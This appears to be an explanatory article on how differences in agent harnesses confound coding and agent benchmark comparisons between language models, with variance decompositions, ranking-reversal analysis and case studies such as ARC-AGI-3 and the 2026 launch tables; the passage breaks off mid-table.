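# How harness differences confound comparisons between language models, and what matching the agentic environment can isolate

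## What a harness is and how it enters a model's score

A harness is the software that turns a language model into an agent. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. The harness sends it a description of the job and the available actions. It then uses a real computer to carry out the actions the model requests and returns the results, repeating these steps until the job is done or a limit ends the run. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two widely used harnesses for programming. Many papers call this software a scaffold.

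Companies and researchers test models on programming tasks and publish the share of tasks that each model solves. No model can attempt such a task without a harness, the software around the model, so each score measures the model and harness together. If two models ran in different harnesses, the gap between their scores combines the effects of the models and the harnesses.

### One task through the loop

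Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) explains that a model draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same input can lead to different outputs, and that it keeps no memory between conversations. The model can therefore use only what it learned in training and the text that the harness sends it. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once.

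Suppose a developer opens a project folder and types "fix the failing tests". According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing a system prompt (standing instructions on how to work), the developer's request, and a list of tools. Tools are actions the harness offers the model, such as reading a file or running a command. Claude Code adds the project's instruction file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes that the model saved in earlier sessions, and what Anthropic calls system reminders, which are messages the developer didn't type. In another harness, the same model would start the same job from different text and might reason for a different length of time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark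 results, notes that some harnesses set or adjust how much a model reasons, in ways that an outside tester can't inspect or correct.

The model answers with a request, in this case to run the test suite. The form of the request is a design choice. The first version of mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small harness, extracted commands from the model's ordinary text. The second uses tool calling, a structured format in which the model names a tool and its arguments. The second version also stopped setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The first had set it to zero for every model that allowed this. SWE-bench's maintainers, who use mini-SWE-agent to compare models, warn that results from the two versions are "not necessarily comparable".

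Next the harness runs the command and sends back the output. One round of request, execution and returned output is a step. Harness designers can vary much of this process, especially how the model reads and edits files. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with eight predefined tools. Its reading tool returns a file with line numbers, and its editing tool replaces one exact string with another. The harness rejects edits to any file the model hasn't yet read in that session. After an edit to a Python file, it runs a quick check and attaches any problems to the result, so syntax errors are reported immediately. With only a command line, the model might not find the same error until it next ran the code. When an action fails, this harness returns the error as text so the model can try something else.

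mini-SWE-agent has none of these file tools. It executes each command as a separate process, so a change of folder in one command no longer holds in the next.

The history grows with every step, and in a long job file contents and test logs take up most of the room. Context management is the set of rules that keep the history from filling the context window. Without such rules, the history can reach the window's limit, and in Fan and colleagues' version without them, the run then ends with an error. Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary as it nears the limit, which Anthropic calls compaction. The summary keeps the developer's requests and key pieces of code, but it can lose detailed instructions from early in the session. A harness can also save room by giving part of the work to a sub-agent, another model session with its own context window. If a sub-agent searches forty files,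 the main session receives only its summary.

The run stops when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) identifies two such limits in the code of the first version, one on cost and one on the number of steps. Some harnesses also intervene before a limit is reached. Fan and colleagues' harness checks for consecutive identical tool calls and inserts a reminder when the model seems stuck.

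Limits affect some models more than others. The Terminal-Bench team gave every task in version 4.0 of its command-line benchmark eight hours, a limit that frontier models rarely or never reached. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The team had not enabled a setting that allows outputs of 128,000 tokens, which it thinks might have helped. Some of Sonnet 5's errors may therefore come from a configuration choice that another tester would have made differently.

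### Three harnesses compared

Anthropic says of its own product that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Harnesses differ greatly in how much they add around the model.

| Harness | Who builds it | How the model acts | What happens to a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | The Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench | One tool, the bash command line | Every step stays in full; no context management |
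| Claude Code | Anthropic | Separate tools for reading, editing and searching files, running commands and searching the web; can start sub-agents | Automatic summary near the limit |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Tools that read and write files and run programs | The user can set the context window's size in a configuration file |

The core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python. Its developers at SWE-agent say the small size helps research because it keeps attention on the model rather than the software around it. Claude Code and Codex CLI are native harnesses, which developers build and tune for their own models, but other models can run in them too. The Terminal-Bench team ran GLM 5.2 in Claude Code for version 3.0 of its benchmark, and it lists every result as a model with its harness in brackets.

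### The program that runs and grades the test

A harness works on the task, while a separate program sets the task up and marks the result. One such program is Harbor, which comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench. A Harbor task consists of an instruction, a test script and a container, which is an isolated computer environment that Harbor can create afresh for each attempt. Harbor starts the container, passes the instruction to the harness, waits for it to finish and then runs the test script on what it left behind.

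The Terminal-Bench team's instructions include a command with separate options for the benchmark, the harness (Claude Code) and the model (Claude Sonnet 5). A tester can therefore replace the harness without changing the rest of the command. Terminology varies, however. Harbor's manual calls the harness an "agent", while some older grading programs have "harness" in their names.

Inspect is another program of this kind. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Harbor* loads Harbor's tasks into Inspect, which by default runs the model in its own simple loop of alternating reasoning and action. Two testers can therefore run the same Terminal-Bench tasks on the same model with default settings and still use different harnesses.

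Testers usually report a pass rate, the share of tasks whose result passes the benchmark's tests. They generally average it over several attempts. Most of the pass rates below come from three benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Human annotators selected them from the 2,294 in the original SWE-bench after checking that each was clear and solvable. According to Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, the model must produce a patch, a set of changes to the project's code, and the grading program runs unit tests on it.

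SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark of the same kind from the data company Scale AI. Morph, a vendor of coding tools, reports that the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks and that Scale AI publishes a ranking of models on these tasks, using a standardised harness and one attempt per task.

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks, such as compiling software, training models and configuring systems. Version 2.0, described in *Terminal-Bench* (2026), has 89 tasks, each with its own environment, tests and a human-written solution.

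Terminal-Bench has changed so often that a score means little without a version number. Version 2.0 appeared in November 2025. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, they needed repair because outside software had changed since the tasks were written, time or machine limits were too tight for valid solutions to finish, or the instructions did not match the tests. Version 3.0, from July 2026, is a harder set of 74 tasks. Version 4.0 dropped 8 of those and recalibrated the limits on time, processors and memory.

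Under its current rule, Terminal-Bench regrades old attempts if such an update changes only the tests, but requires new runs if it changes the prompts, tools or machine resources. The rule is right to cover more than the harness, because a model that runs out of memory fails the task in any harness. The agentic environment includes the harness and the files, network access, machine resources and limits that surround a run.

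### Confounding

Comparing Claude in Claude Code with GPT in Codex CLI changes both the model and the harness, so we can't tell from the scores alone which model is better. Statisticians call this confounding. The same model can also score differently in different harnesses. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, for example, Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's own harness.

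The problem is older than coding agents. In 2023 users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that the top model, LLaMA-65B, scored far lower there than in its developers' paper. The test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares the same models' scores in three test programs. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% in the original program from Berkeley, 63.7% in Stanford's HELM and 48.8% in EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used.

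The prompts differed by only a few words, but the scoring differed more. Berkeley's program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. HELM required the model to produce the right letter out of all possible tokens. EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. The choice of program also affected the ranking, since LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B in the first two programs and lost to it in the third. Adding a constant would not have reconciled the scores, because switching from HELM to EleutherAI's program lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 14.9 percentage points and raised that of the much weaker GPT-NeoX-20B by 7.7.

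EleutherAI's contributors then rewrote their MMLU test to match the original, but reported scores for the same model still differed. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites Google's Gemini, for which the developers reported 71.8% and outside researchers reported 65.22%.

The software in those tests only gave the model a question and read its answer, but with agents it also determines what the model can do. In March 2024 John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-agent, a harness with commands and file displays designed for a language model instead of a human programmer. It solved 12.47% of the original SWE-bench. Their paper is the usual starting point for the idea that the interface matters in its own right, and Fan and colleagues cite it as evidence that changing the harness can substantially alter a fixed model's performance.

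In 2025 the same team released a smaller harness, mini-SWE-agent, and wrote that more capable models no longer needed much of the special interface. It reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified that July, and later more than 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The models, the harness and the set of tasks had all changed since the 12.47% result, so these three figures can't show how much each change contributed to the gain, or that the interface has stopped mattering.

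## What a difference between two scores is made of

A standard equation from statistics separates the parts of a score. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, apply it to agents that do medical tasks. With their letters slightly changed, the score of model *i* in harness *j* on run *r* is

$$y_{ijr} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijr}$$

The definitions assume that every model ran in every harness equally often. The overall mean, μ, is the average of all the scores. The model effect, α, is a model's average across the harnesses minus μ. The harness effect, β, is a harness's average across the models minus μ. The interaction, γ, is what remains of the average score of a model-harness pair after subtracting μ, α and β. Run noise, ε, is a single run's score minus its pair's average.

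An interaction exists when a change of harness helps some models more than others. If a new harness raises every model's score by 5 points, the harness effect accounts for the whole change. If it raises one model's score by 9 points and another's by 1, the average rise is still 5, and the interaction adds 4 points to the first model's score and subtracts 4 from the second's. Hugging Face's MMLU scores contain an interaction, since the same change of test program lowered LLaMA-65B's score and raised GPT-NeoX-20B's. An interaction large enough to change which of two models scores higher causes a ranking reversal.

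### What each comparison leaves in

Suppose model 1 runs in harness A and model 2 in harness B. Subtracting one score from the other removes only the overall mean:

$$y_{1A} - y_{2B} = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + (\beta_A - \beta_B) + (\gamma_{1A} - \gamma_{2B}) + (\varepsilon_{1A} - \varepsilon_{2B})$$

The tester wants to know the first bracket, the difference between the models, but observes only the sum of all four. Repeating the runs and averaging the scores shrinks the last bracket, the random noise, but doesn't change the harness effect or the interaction.

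If both models run in harness A, the harness effect cancels:

$$y_{1A} - y_{2A} = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + (\gamma_{1A} - \gamma_{2A}) + (\varepsilon_{1A} - \varepsilon_{2A})$$

Running both models in harness A removes the harness's effect on the comparison if it helps them equally, but not if it suits model 1 better than model 2. Apart from noise, the gap between their scores shows which model does better in harness A, but it is only an estimate of which does better in general.

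A tester can also run both models in several harnesses and compare their averages. With *J* harnesses, the gap becomes

$$\bar{y}_1 - \bar{y}_2 = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}(\gamma_{1j} - \gamma_{2j}) + (\bar{\varepsilon}_1 - \bar{\varepsilon}_2)$$

The middle term is exactly zero for the harnesses in the experiment because a model's effect is defined as its average over those harnesses. A different set of harnesses would give the model a different effect. If the tester wants to generalize to other harnesses, the tested ones are a sample, and the interaction remains a source of error. The variance of that error is inversely proportional to the number of harnesses tested.

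Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate how much this matters on existing leaderboards. They measure the reliability of a model ranking as the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between models:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n_T + \sigma_{MH}^2/n_H + \sigma_e^2/(n_T n_H)}$$

The numerator is the variance of the model effects. In the denominator, σ²<sub>MT</sub> is the variance from models differing in which tasks are hard for them, σ²<sub>MH</sub> is the variance of the interaction between model and harness, and σ²<sub>e</sub> is the remaining variance. The number of tasks is *n*<sub>T</sub> and the number of harnesses is *n*<sub>H</sub>. The harness effect doesn't appear because it shifts every model's score equally, so it can't change their order. Adding tasks shrinks every source of error except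 the model-harness interaction, which shrinks only as the tester adds harnesses.

Hardy and colleagues fitted this to nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Even adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

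In the same data, rankings of complete model-harness pairs had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, depending on the benchmark, while rankings of models alone had reliabilities of 0.148 to 0.841. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which product to use even when it is a poor guide to which model is better. The low figures are rough, though, because two or three harnesses are too few to generalize from. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the model rankings from two harnesses agree. Their estimate for Online-Mind2Web is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

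### A worked example

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind for their position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026). They paired three models with three harnesses and ran each pair twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The task order, grading, 50-step limit and 120-second limit per step stayed the same.

The minimal harness keeps the whole history in order, describes its tools at length, returns raw error messages and never retries a failed tool. The improved harness summarises old steps, retrieves the relevant ones, shortens the tool descriptions, gives structured error messages and tries a failed tool up to three times. The full harness adds a self-check at every step, detection of repeated actions, fuller checks on the output and a way to return to an earlier state.

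| Pass rate, % | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Harness average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Suppose one company had published GPT-5.4's score in the minimal harness and another had published GLM-5.1's score in the full one. GPT-5.4 would appear to be 10.5 points worse. We can split that gap using the rest of the grid. The model effect favours GPT-5.4, which averages 0.8 points more than GLM-5.1. The minimal harness averages 10.0 points less than the full one. The remaining −1.3 points are interaction, mostly because GLM-5.1 did better in the full harness than its own average and the harness's average would predict.

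The table below splits five possible comparisons of the two models in the same way. A positive number favours GPT-5.4.

| Harness for GPT-5.4 | Harness for GLM-5.1 | Gap | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Full | −10.5 | +0.8 | −10.0 | −1.3 |
| Full | Minimal | +11.0 | +0.8 | +10.0 | +0.2 |
| Minimal | Minimal | +2.5 | +0.8 | 0 | +1.7 |
| Improved | Improved | +2.0 | +0.8 | 0 | +1.2 |
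| Full | Full | −2.0 | +0.8 | 0 | −2.8 |

Matching the harness shrinks the gap from more than 10 points to 2.5 or less. Which model scores higher still depends on the harness, because in each matched comparison the interaction is larger than the difference between the model effects.

The +0.8 figure also depends on which harnesses are averaged. Averaging only the minimal and improved harnesses would give GPT-5.4 a lead of 2.25 points, while averaging only the improved and full harnesses would make the two models tie exactly.

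These numbers also contain some noise from run to run. The two runs of a pair never differed by more than one task, but two runs are too few to measure the noise well. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that studies of this kind generally run each combination only once or twice.

### Harness variance and model variance

Zhang and colleagues use the grid to support what they call the binding constraint thesis. They claim that on long tasks with leading models of similar strength, differences between harnesses account for more of the variance in scores than differences between models. If they are right, leaderboard readers often credit models with gains that came from harnesses.

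Their measure takes the variance of each model's three scores across harnesses, meaning the average squared distance from the model's mean. This variance averages 18.48 over the three models. The same calculation for each harness across the models gives an average of 2.37, so the variance across harnesses is 7.8 times the variance across models. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5.0.

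Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction enters both averages in equal amounts. Whether the ratio is above or below one therefore depends only on the harness effects and the model effects, and the ratio doesn't show how large the interaction is. Across the nine averages in the grid, harness effects make up 88% of the variation, the interaction 9% and model effects 3%. About three quarters of the ratio's model variance is actually interaction.

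The 88% is a good reason not to compare models across harnesses like these. Running both models in one harness removes it, but the tester should still worry about the 9% and the 3%. On this grid, the 9% that a shared harness leaves in the score is about three times as large as the 3% the tester wants to measure.

How far the ratio applies elsewhere depends on which models and harnesses are in the grid, and Zhang and colleagues chose both deliberately. They picked models with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so model variance was bound to be small. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below Kimi K2.6 in every harness would have lowered the ratio from 7.8 to about 0.2.

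The minimal harness was also a deliberately weak baseline, with no retries, summaries or checks. Excluding it lowers the ratio to 3.3, so the weak baseline explains much of the ratio's size but not why it is above one.

Scores at the strong end of the grid are also low compared with outside results. On Vals AI's SWE-bench page, the same three models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, and scored between 11 and 16 points higher than in the full harness with its elaborate checking and recovery. GPT-5.4 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.1 76.4% and Kimi K2.6 76.2%. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because Vals AI used all 500 tasks, ran GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting and allowed the longest possible outputs, whereas Zhang and colleagues used each provider's default settings and capped outputs at 4,096 tokens. Still, some of the harness variance in the grid may come from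 repairing problems that the other settings created.

In other experiments, the model sometimes affected scores more than the harness did, and sometimes less. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models, from small to leading ones, on 54 benchmarks. The range of their estimated model effects was 5.2 times that of the harness effects. In the medical experiments of Wang and colleagues, harness variance was between 0.18 and 0.64 times model variance across four kinds of task. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, the harness had the larger effect. Changing it raised one model's score by 11.0 points out of 100, while the two changes of model that the paper compares made differences of 5.1 and 6.0 points.

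These results are compatible, because the model matters more when the models differ greatly in ability, and the harness can matter more when they are close. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to models of comparable strength and don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal. They also concede that harness variance depends on which harnesses are sampled, and that there is no standard measure of how different two harnesses are. The grid shows that harness variance can be much larger than model variance, but it can't show how often, because its models and harnesses weren't a random sample of those in use.

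### Ranking reversals

An apparent interaction between model and harness can be an artefact of measuring success in percentages. Suppose two models pass 50% and 73% of tasks, and a better harness multiplies each model's odds of success by a little over seven. Their pass rates become 88% and 95%, so the gap shrinks from 23 points to 7 even though the harness improved both models' odds by the same factor. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates the same problem with memory research, where two influences whose effects on memory strength add up appear to interact when researchers measure the chance of recall.

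According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a paper on measurement in psychology, some order-preserving change of scale can remove any interaction in which the lines on a graph don't cross. No such change can remove a reversal, where the lines do cross, because the scores stay in the same order. If one model really leads in one harness and trails in another, a model effect alone can't describe both results.

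Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, each of which takes two models and two harnesses and checks whether the order changes. The count sounds more impressive than it is. With three harnesses, if two models don't keep the same order throughout, one harness must disagree with the other two, and this counts as two reversals. Six is the most that a grid of this size can produce. It reflects three facts:

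- GLM-5.1 beats GPT-5.4 only in the full harness.
- Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.4 only in the improved harness.
- Kimi K2.6 beats GLM-5.1 only in the improved harness.

Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 is half a point, or one more success in 200 attempts. Two of the six reversals depend on that lead, and a third depends on GLM-5.1's half-point lead over Kimi K2.6 in the minimal harness. Both pairs were tied in the first of the two runs, so only three of the reversals appear in that run. All six appear in the second.

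The other three are more consistent between runs. GLM-5.1 beat GPT-5.4 by two tasks in the full harness on both runs, and lost to it by two or three tasks in the other harnesses. Kimi K2.6 beat GLM-5.1 in the improved harness by two tasks on the first run and three on the second, but lost to it by five in the full harness on both runs.

Agreement between reruns doesn't show whether these orders would hold on other tasks. If two models disagreed on 15 of the 100 tasks, the choice of tasks alone would give the gap between their scores a standard error of nearly 4 points. A two-point gap could easily disappear or change sign with another 100 tasks, so the reversals are reasonable evidence about this set of tasks but weak evidence about coding in general.

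*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a smaller experiment with the same limits, tested three models in four simple harnesses on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. GPT-4o scored between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one harness and below both in another. Sonnet led Haiku by one task in most harnesses but by three in one. Each model attempted 15 tasks once in each harness, so a single task changes a score by 6.7 points.

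Evidence from a wider range of models suggests that reversals may occur mostly between models of similar ability. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimated the abilities of models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 once from runs in Terminus 2 alone and once from runs in many harnesses, with a separate term for each harness. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.974. This figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because the average model was run in only about three harnesses, one of which was Terminus 2. A high correlation across strong and weak models also doesn't rule out frequent reversals among the few at the top.

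### The harness as a controller

Zhang and colleagues also use control engineering to give a theoretical reason to expect large harness effects. In that field, a controller observes a system and corrects it when it goes off course. The harness acts as the model's controller because it determines what the model sees after each action and can detect a mistake and require another attempt. Small mistakes accumulate over dozens of steps unless something corrects them, so on this view, reliability over a long task is a property of the harness.

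According to the argument, a good harness increases stability and reduces context drift and control lag. Stability is the tendency of a run to return to useful work after an error. Context drift is the loss of relevant information from what the model sees. Control lag is the number of steps between detecting a problem and correcting it.

The run logs fit this account. In the minimal harness, the models often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The improved harness kept them to smaller changes, but it sometimes let them treat failed edits and tests that hadn't run as progress. The full harness caught both problems.

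The account still does not establish the thesis. Zhang and colleagues call the minimal harness "open-loop", meaning that it has no feedback, but it returns raw errors to the model, which can read them and correct itself. Some of the control therefore lies in the model, and a better model may need less help. More fundamentally, the theory explains why harnesses matter but not why they should matter more than models, which only measurements can show.

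Zhang and colleagues did not measure the three properties in their grid. They propose a more direct test but state that they haven't run it. The test would shuffle the retrieved context or slightly alter numbers in tool outputs, then check whether a better harness keeps the results steadier.

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) first tested a harness that fixed the order of operations, forced the choice of tool, checked outputs and allowed a limited number of retries. Across four combinations of model and task, this harness did not reliably make repeated runs more alike, and in two of them it made runs significantly less alike. Requiring a plan, which the harness checked before any tool call, then brought all four combinations to perfect or nearly perfect consistency. The experiment supports the view that a harness can govern reliability, but it also shows that checks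 and retries, two of the main ingredients of the improved and full harnesses, don't guarantee it.

### Objections that Zhang and colleagues answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that better models will not make the harness unimportant, because harnesses have become more complex as models have improved and no model upgrade can replace missing feedback. Products such as Claude Code have indeed become more complex, but complexity is a poor measure of how much harness a model needs. On the Vals AI page, Claude Opus 5 reached 97% in mini-SWE-agent, so a strong model needed very little harness on that benchmark.

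They answer the objection that interactions are too small to matter by citing their reversals and similar cases from public leaderboards. The half-point gaps weaken that answer but don't refute it, because three reversals appeared in both runs.

Another objection is that separating a model from its harness is artificial, because people never use a model without one. Zhang and colleagues accept this for someone choosing a product. But someone who reads a score as a fact about the model needs the separation, because the harness may change while the model stays the same.

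They partly accept the proposal that everyone should use one standard harness. They consider it one of two valid ways to run a test, the other being to vary the harness deliberately and report the variance. In either case, they want testers to disclose the harness's settings. Their reservation about a standard harness is that models and harnesses interact, so any fixed design will suit some models better than others. They acknowledge a related difficulty with their own grid. They judged the three models comparable by their leaderboard positions, which differences between harnesses may also have affected.

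## What public leaderboards and launch announcements show

Most published scores come from leaderboards and launch announcements, where nobody varied the harness systematically, but these scores can still show how misleading it is to compare models run in different harnesses. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated goal. A model scores well if it finishes each level in as few actions as people need on a first attempt.

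In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did so in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% in the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard setup, though *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79%. Using the 81.2% figure, Astra is about 11 points behind Fable in the standard setup, but comparing Astra's score in the adapted setup with Fable's in the standard one would put Astra about 19 points ahead.

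### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, uses two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model writes notes and chooses which ones to carry forward, and the harness discards the rest of the model's reasoning after each action. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations.

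| ARC-AGI-3 score, % | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 | 16.5 |

Fable 5.2's adapter score of 97.72% is an inference, because ARC Prize's *Results* reports that number without naming a harness. It can't be the standard harness if Fable 5.2 scored about 80% with that one, and the adapter is the only other harness listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

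If the inference is right, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 2.3 points when both use an adapter. This is weak evidence that it is the better model, because one game is worth nearly two points. ARC Prize bases its main scores on unpublished games, and there were 55 of them in its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. Both models also score close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. The 11-point gap in the standard harness is better evidence, although it applies only to that harness.

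The adapter scores don't come from one shared harness either. Each model uses its own developer's context management, so adapter runs of different models still differ in software.

How much a model reasons complicates the comparison further. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings in both harnesses.

| Reasoning setting | Standard, % | Provider Adapter, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
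| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The adapter raised scores by 36 to 81 points, depending on the reasoning setting. ARC Prize's headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different settings. Changing the reasoning setting made a large difference in the standard harness but hardly any with the adapter. One plausible explanation is that a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again at every move. On games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

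### A dispute over the standard harness

OpenAI had objected earlier in the summer to the standard harness, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran Sol through its own interface, with retained reasoning and compaction, and reported 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two sides disagreed about whether ARC Prize had reached Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. If it had, the two models were tested in the same harness but through interfaces with different features.

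The original comparison also differed in effort settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a short testing window allowed only a high-effort run of that model, whereas Sol's 7.8% came from its maximum setting. Sol's score also varied with the games used, from 7.78% on the unpublished games to 13.33% on the public ones, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). If OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, its settings added less than a comparison with 7.8% suggests.

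In September, ARC Prize announced that it would report and label scores from both the standard harness and the adapter, but its results page still has a single ARC-AGI-3 column that doesn't name the harness. In that column, OpenAI's best score rises 92 points, from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. In the standard harness, the score rose 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the other 37 points came from the switch to the adapter.

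Those figures also count against Constantin's (2026) headline about the September result, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. In the standard harness, the new model scored far higher than its predecessor, so the harness can't explain the whole gain.

### The September 2026 launches

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the same week that September. Their announcements included scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with a public leaderboard run by the company DataCurve:

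- Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta): 75.4%
- GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI): 74.1%
- Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google): 73.7%
- Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic): 67.4%

*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) found that the companies' comparison tables combine scores from different sources, which complicates the apparent ranking of Meta first and Anthropic well behind. Meta ran its own model but took its competitors' DeepSWE scores from DataCurve's leaderboard. Google took its competitors' DeepSWE scores from there too. For other benchmarks, Google used official leaderboards, the testing company Artificial Analysis and, in one case, a figure from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.1.

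OpenAI's table also appears to contain copied figures. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it repeats four scores from Anthropic's table (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3) and adds Google's own figure for Gemini. Marie calls this strong evidence that OpenAI imported the numbers.

If DataCurve tested the competitors in one harness, their scores in Meta's table are comparable with one another. The launch table is meant to compare Muse Spark with those competitors, but that comparison is less reliable because Muse Spark is the only model Meta ran itself.

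Marie objects when a company gives its new model the latest harness, the highest reasoning setting and a long search for a good configuration, then compares it with older or lower-effort results for other companies' models. She doesn't object to copying scores in itself, since a copied score may be fairer than a new run by a competitor who doesn't know how to set the model up.

Two companies can also publish different scores for the same model on what seems to be the same benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in Anthropic's and Google's tables but 68.3% in Meta's. The gap was larger on AutomationBench, another agent benchmark.

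| AutomationBench score, % | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 46.7 |

Opus 5 leads in both tables, by 7.3 points in one and 3.6 in the other. But combining Opus 5's score from Anthropic with Sol's from Meta would put Sol almost 20 points ahead. Marie suggests that differences in the benchmark's version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring could explain this. The published scores don't show which of these mattered.

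Some launch announcements report the combined effect of a new model and a changed harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that tasks on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, finish 1.9 times faster than with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to both the new model and an update to the Codex harness. The figure is useful to customers who will get both, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the model.

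### One model in many harnesses

Leaderboards that accept outside harnesses provide more direct evidence, because the same model can appear many times. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) collected nine Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026.

| Harness | Builder | Score, % |
|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | ForgeCode | 79.8 |
| Capy | Capy | 75.3 |
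| Terminus-KIRA | KRAFTON AI | 74.7 |
| TongAgents | Bigai | 71.9 |
| Droid | Factory | 69.9 |
| Crux | Roam | 66.9 |
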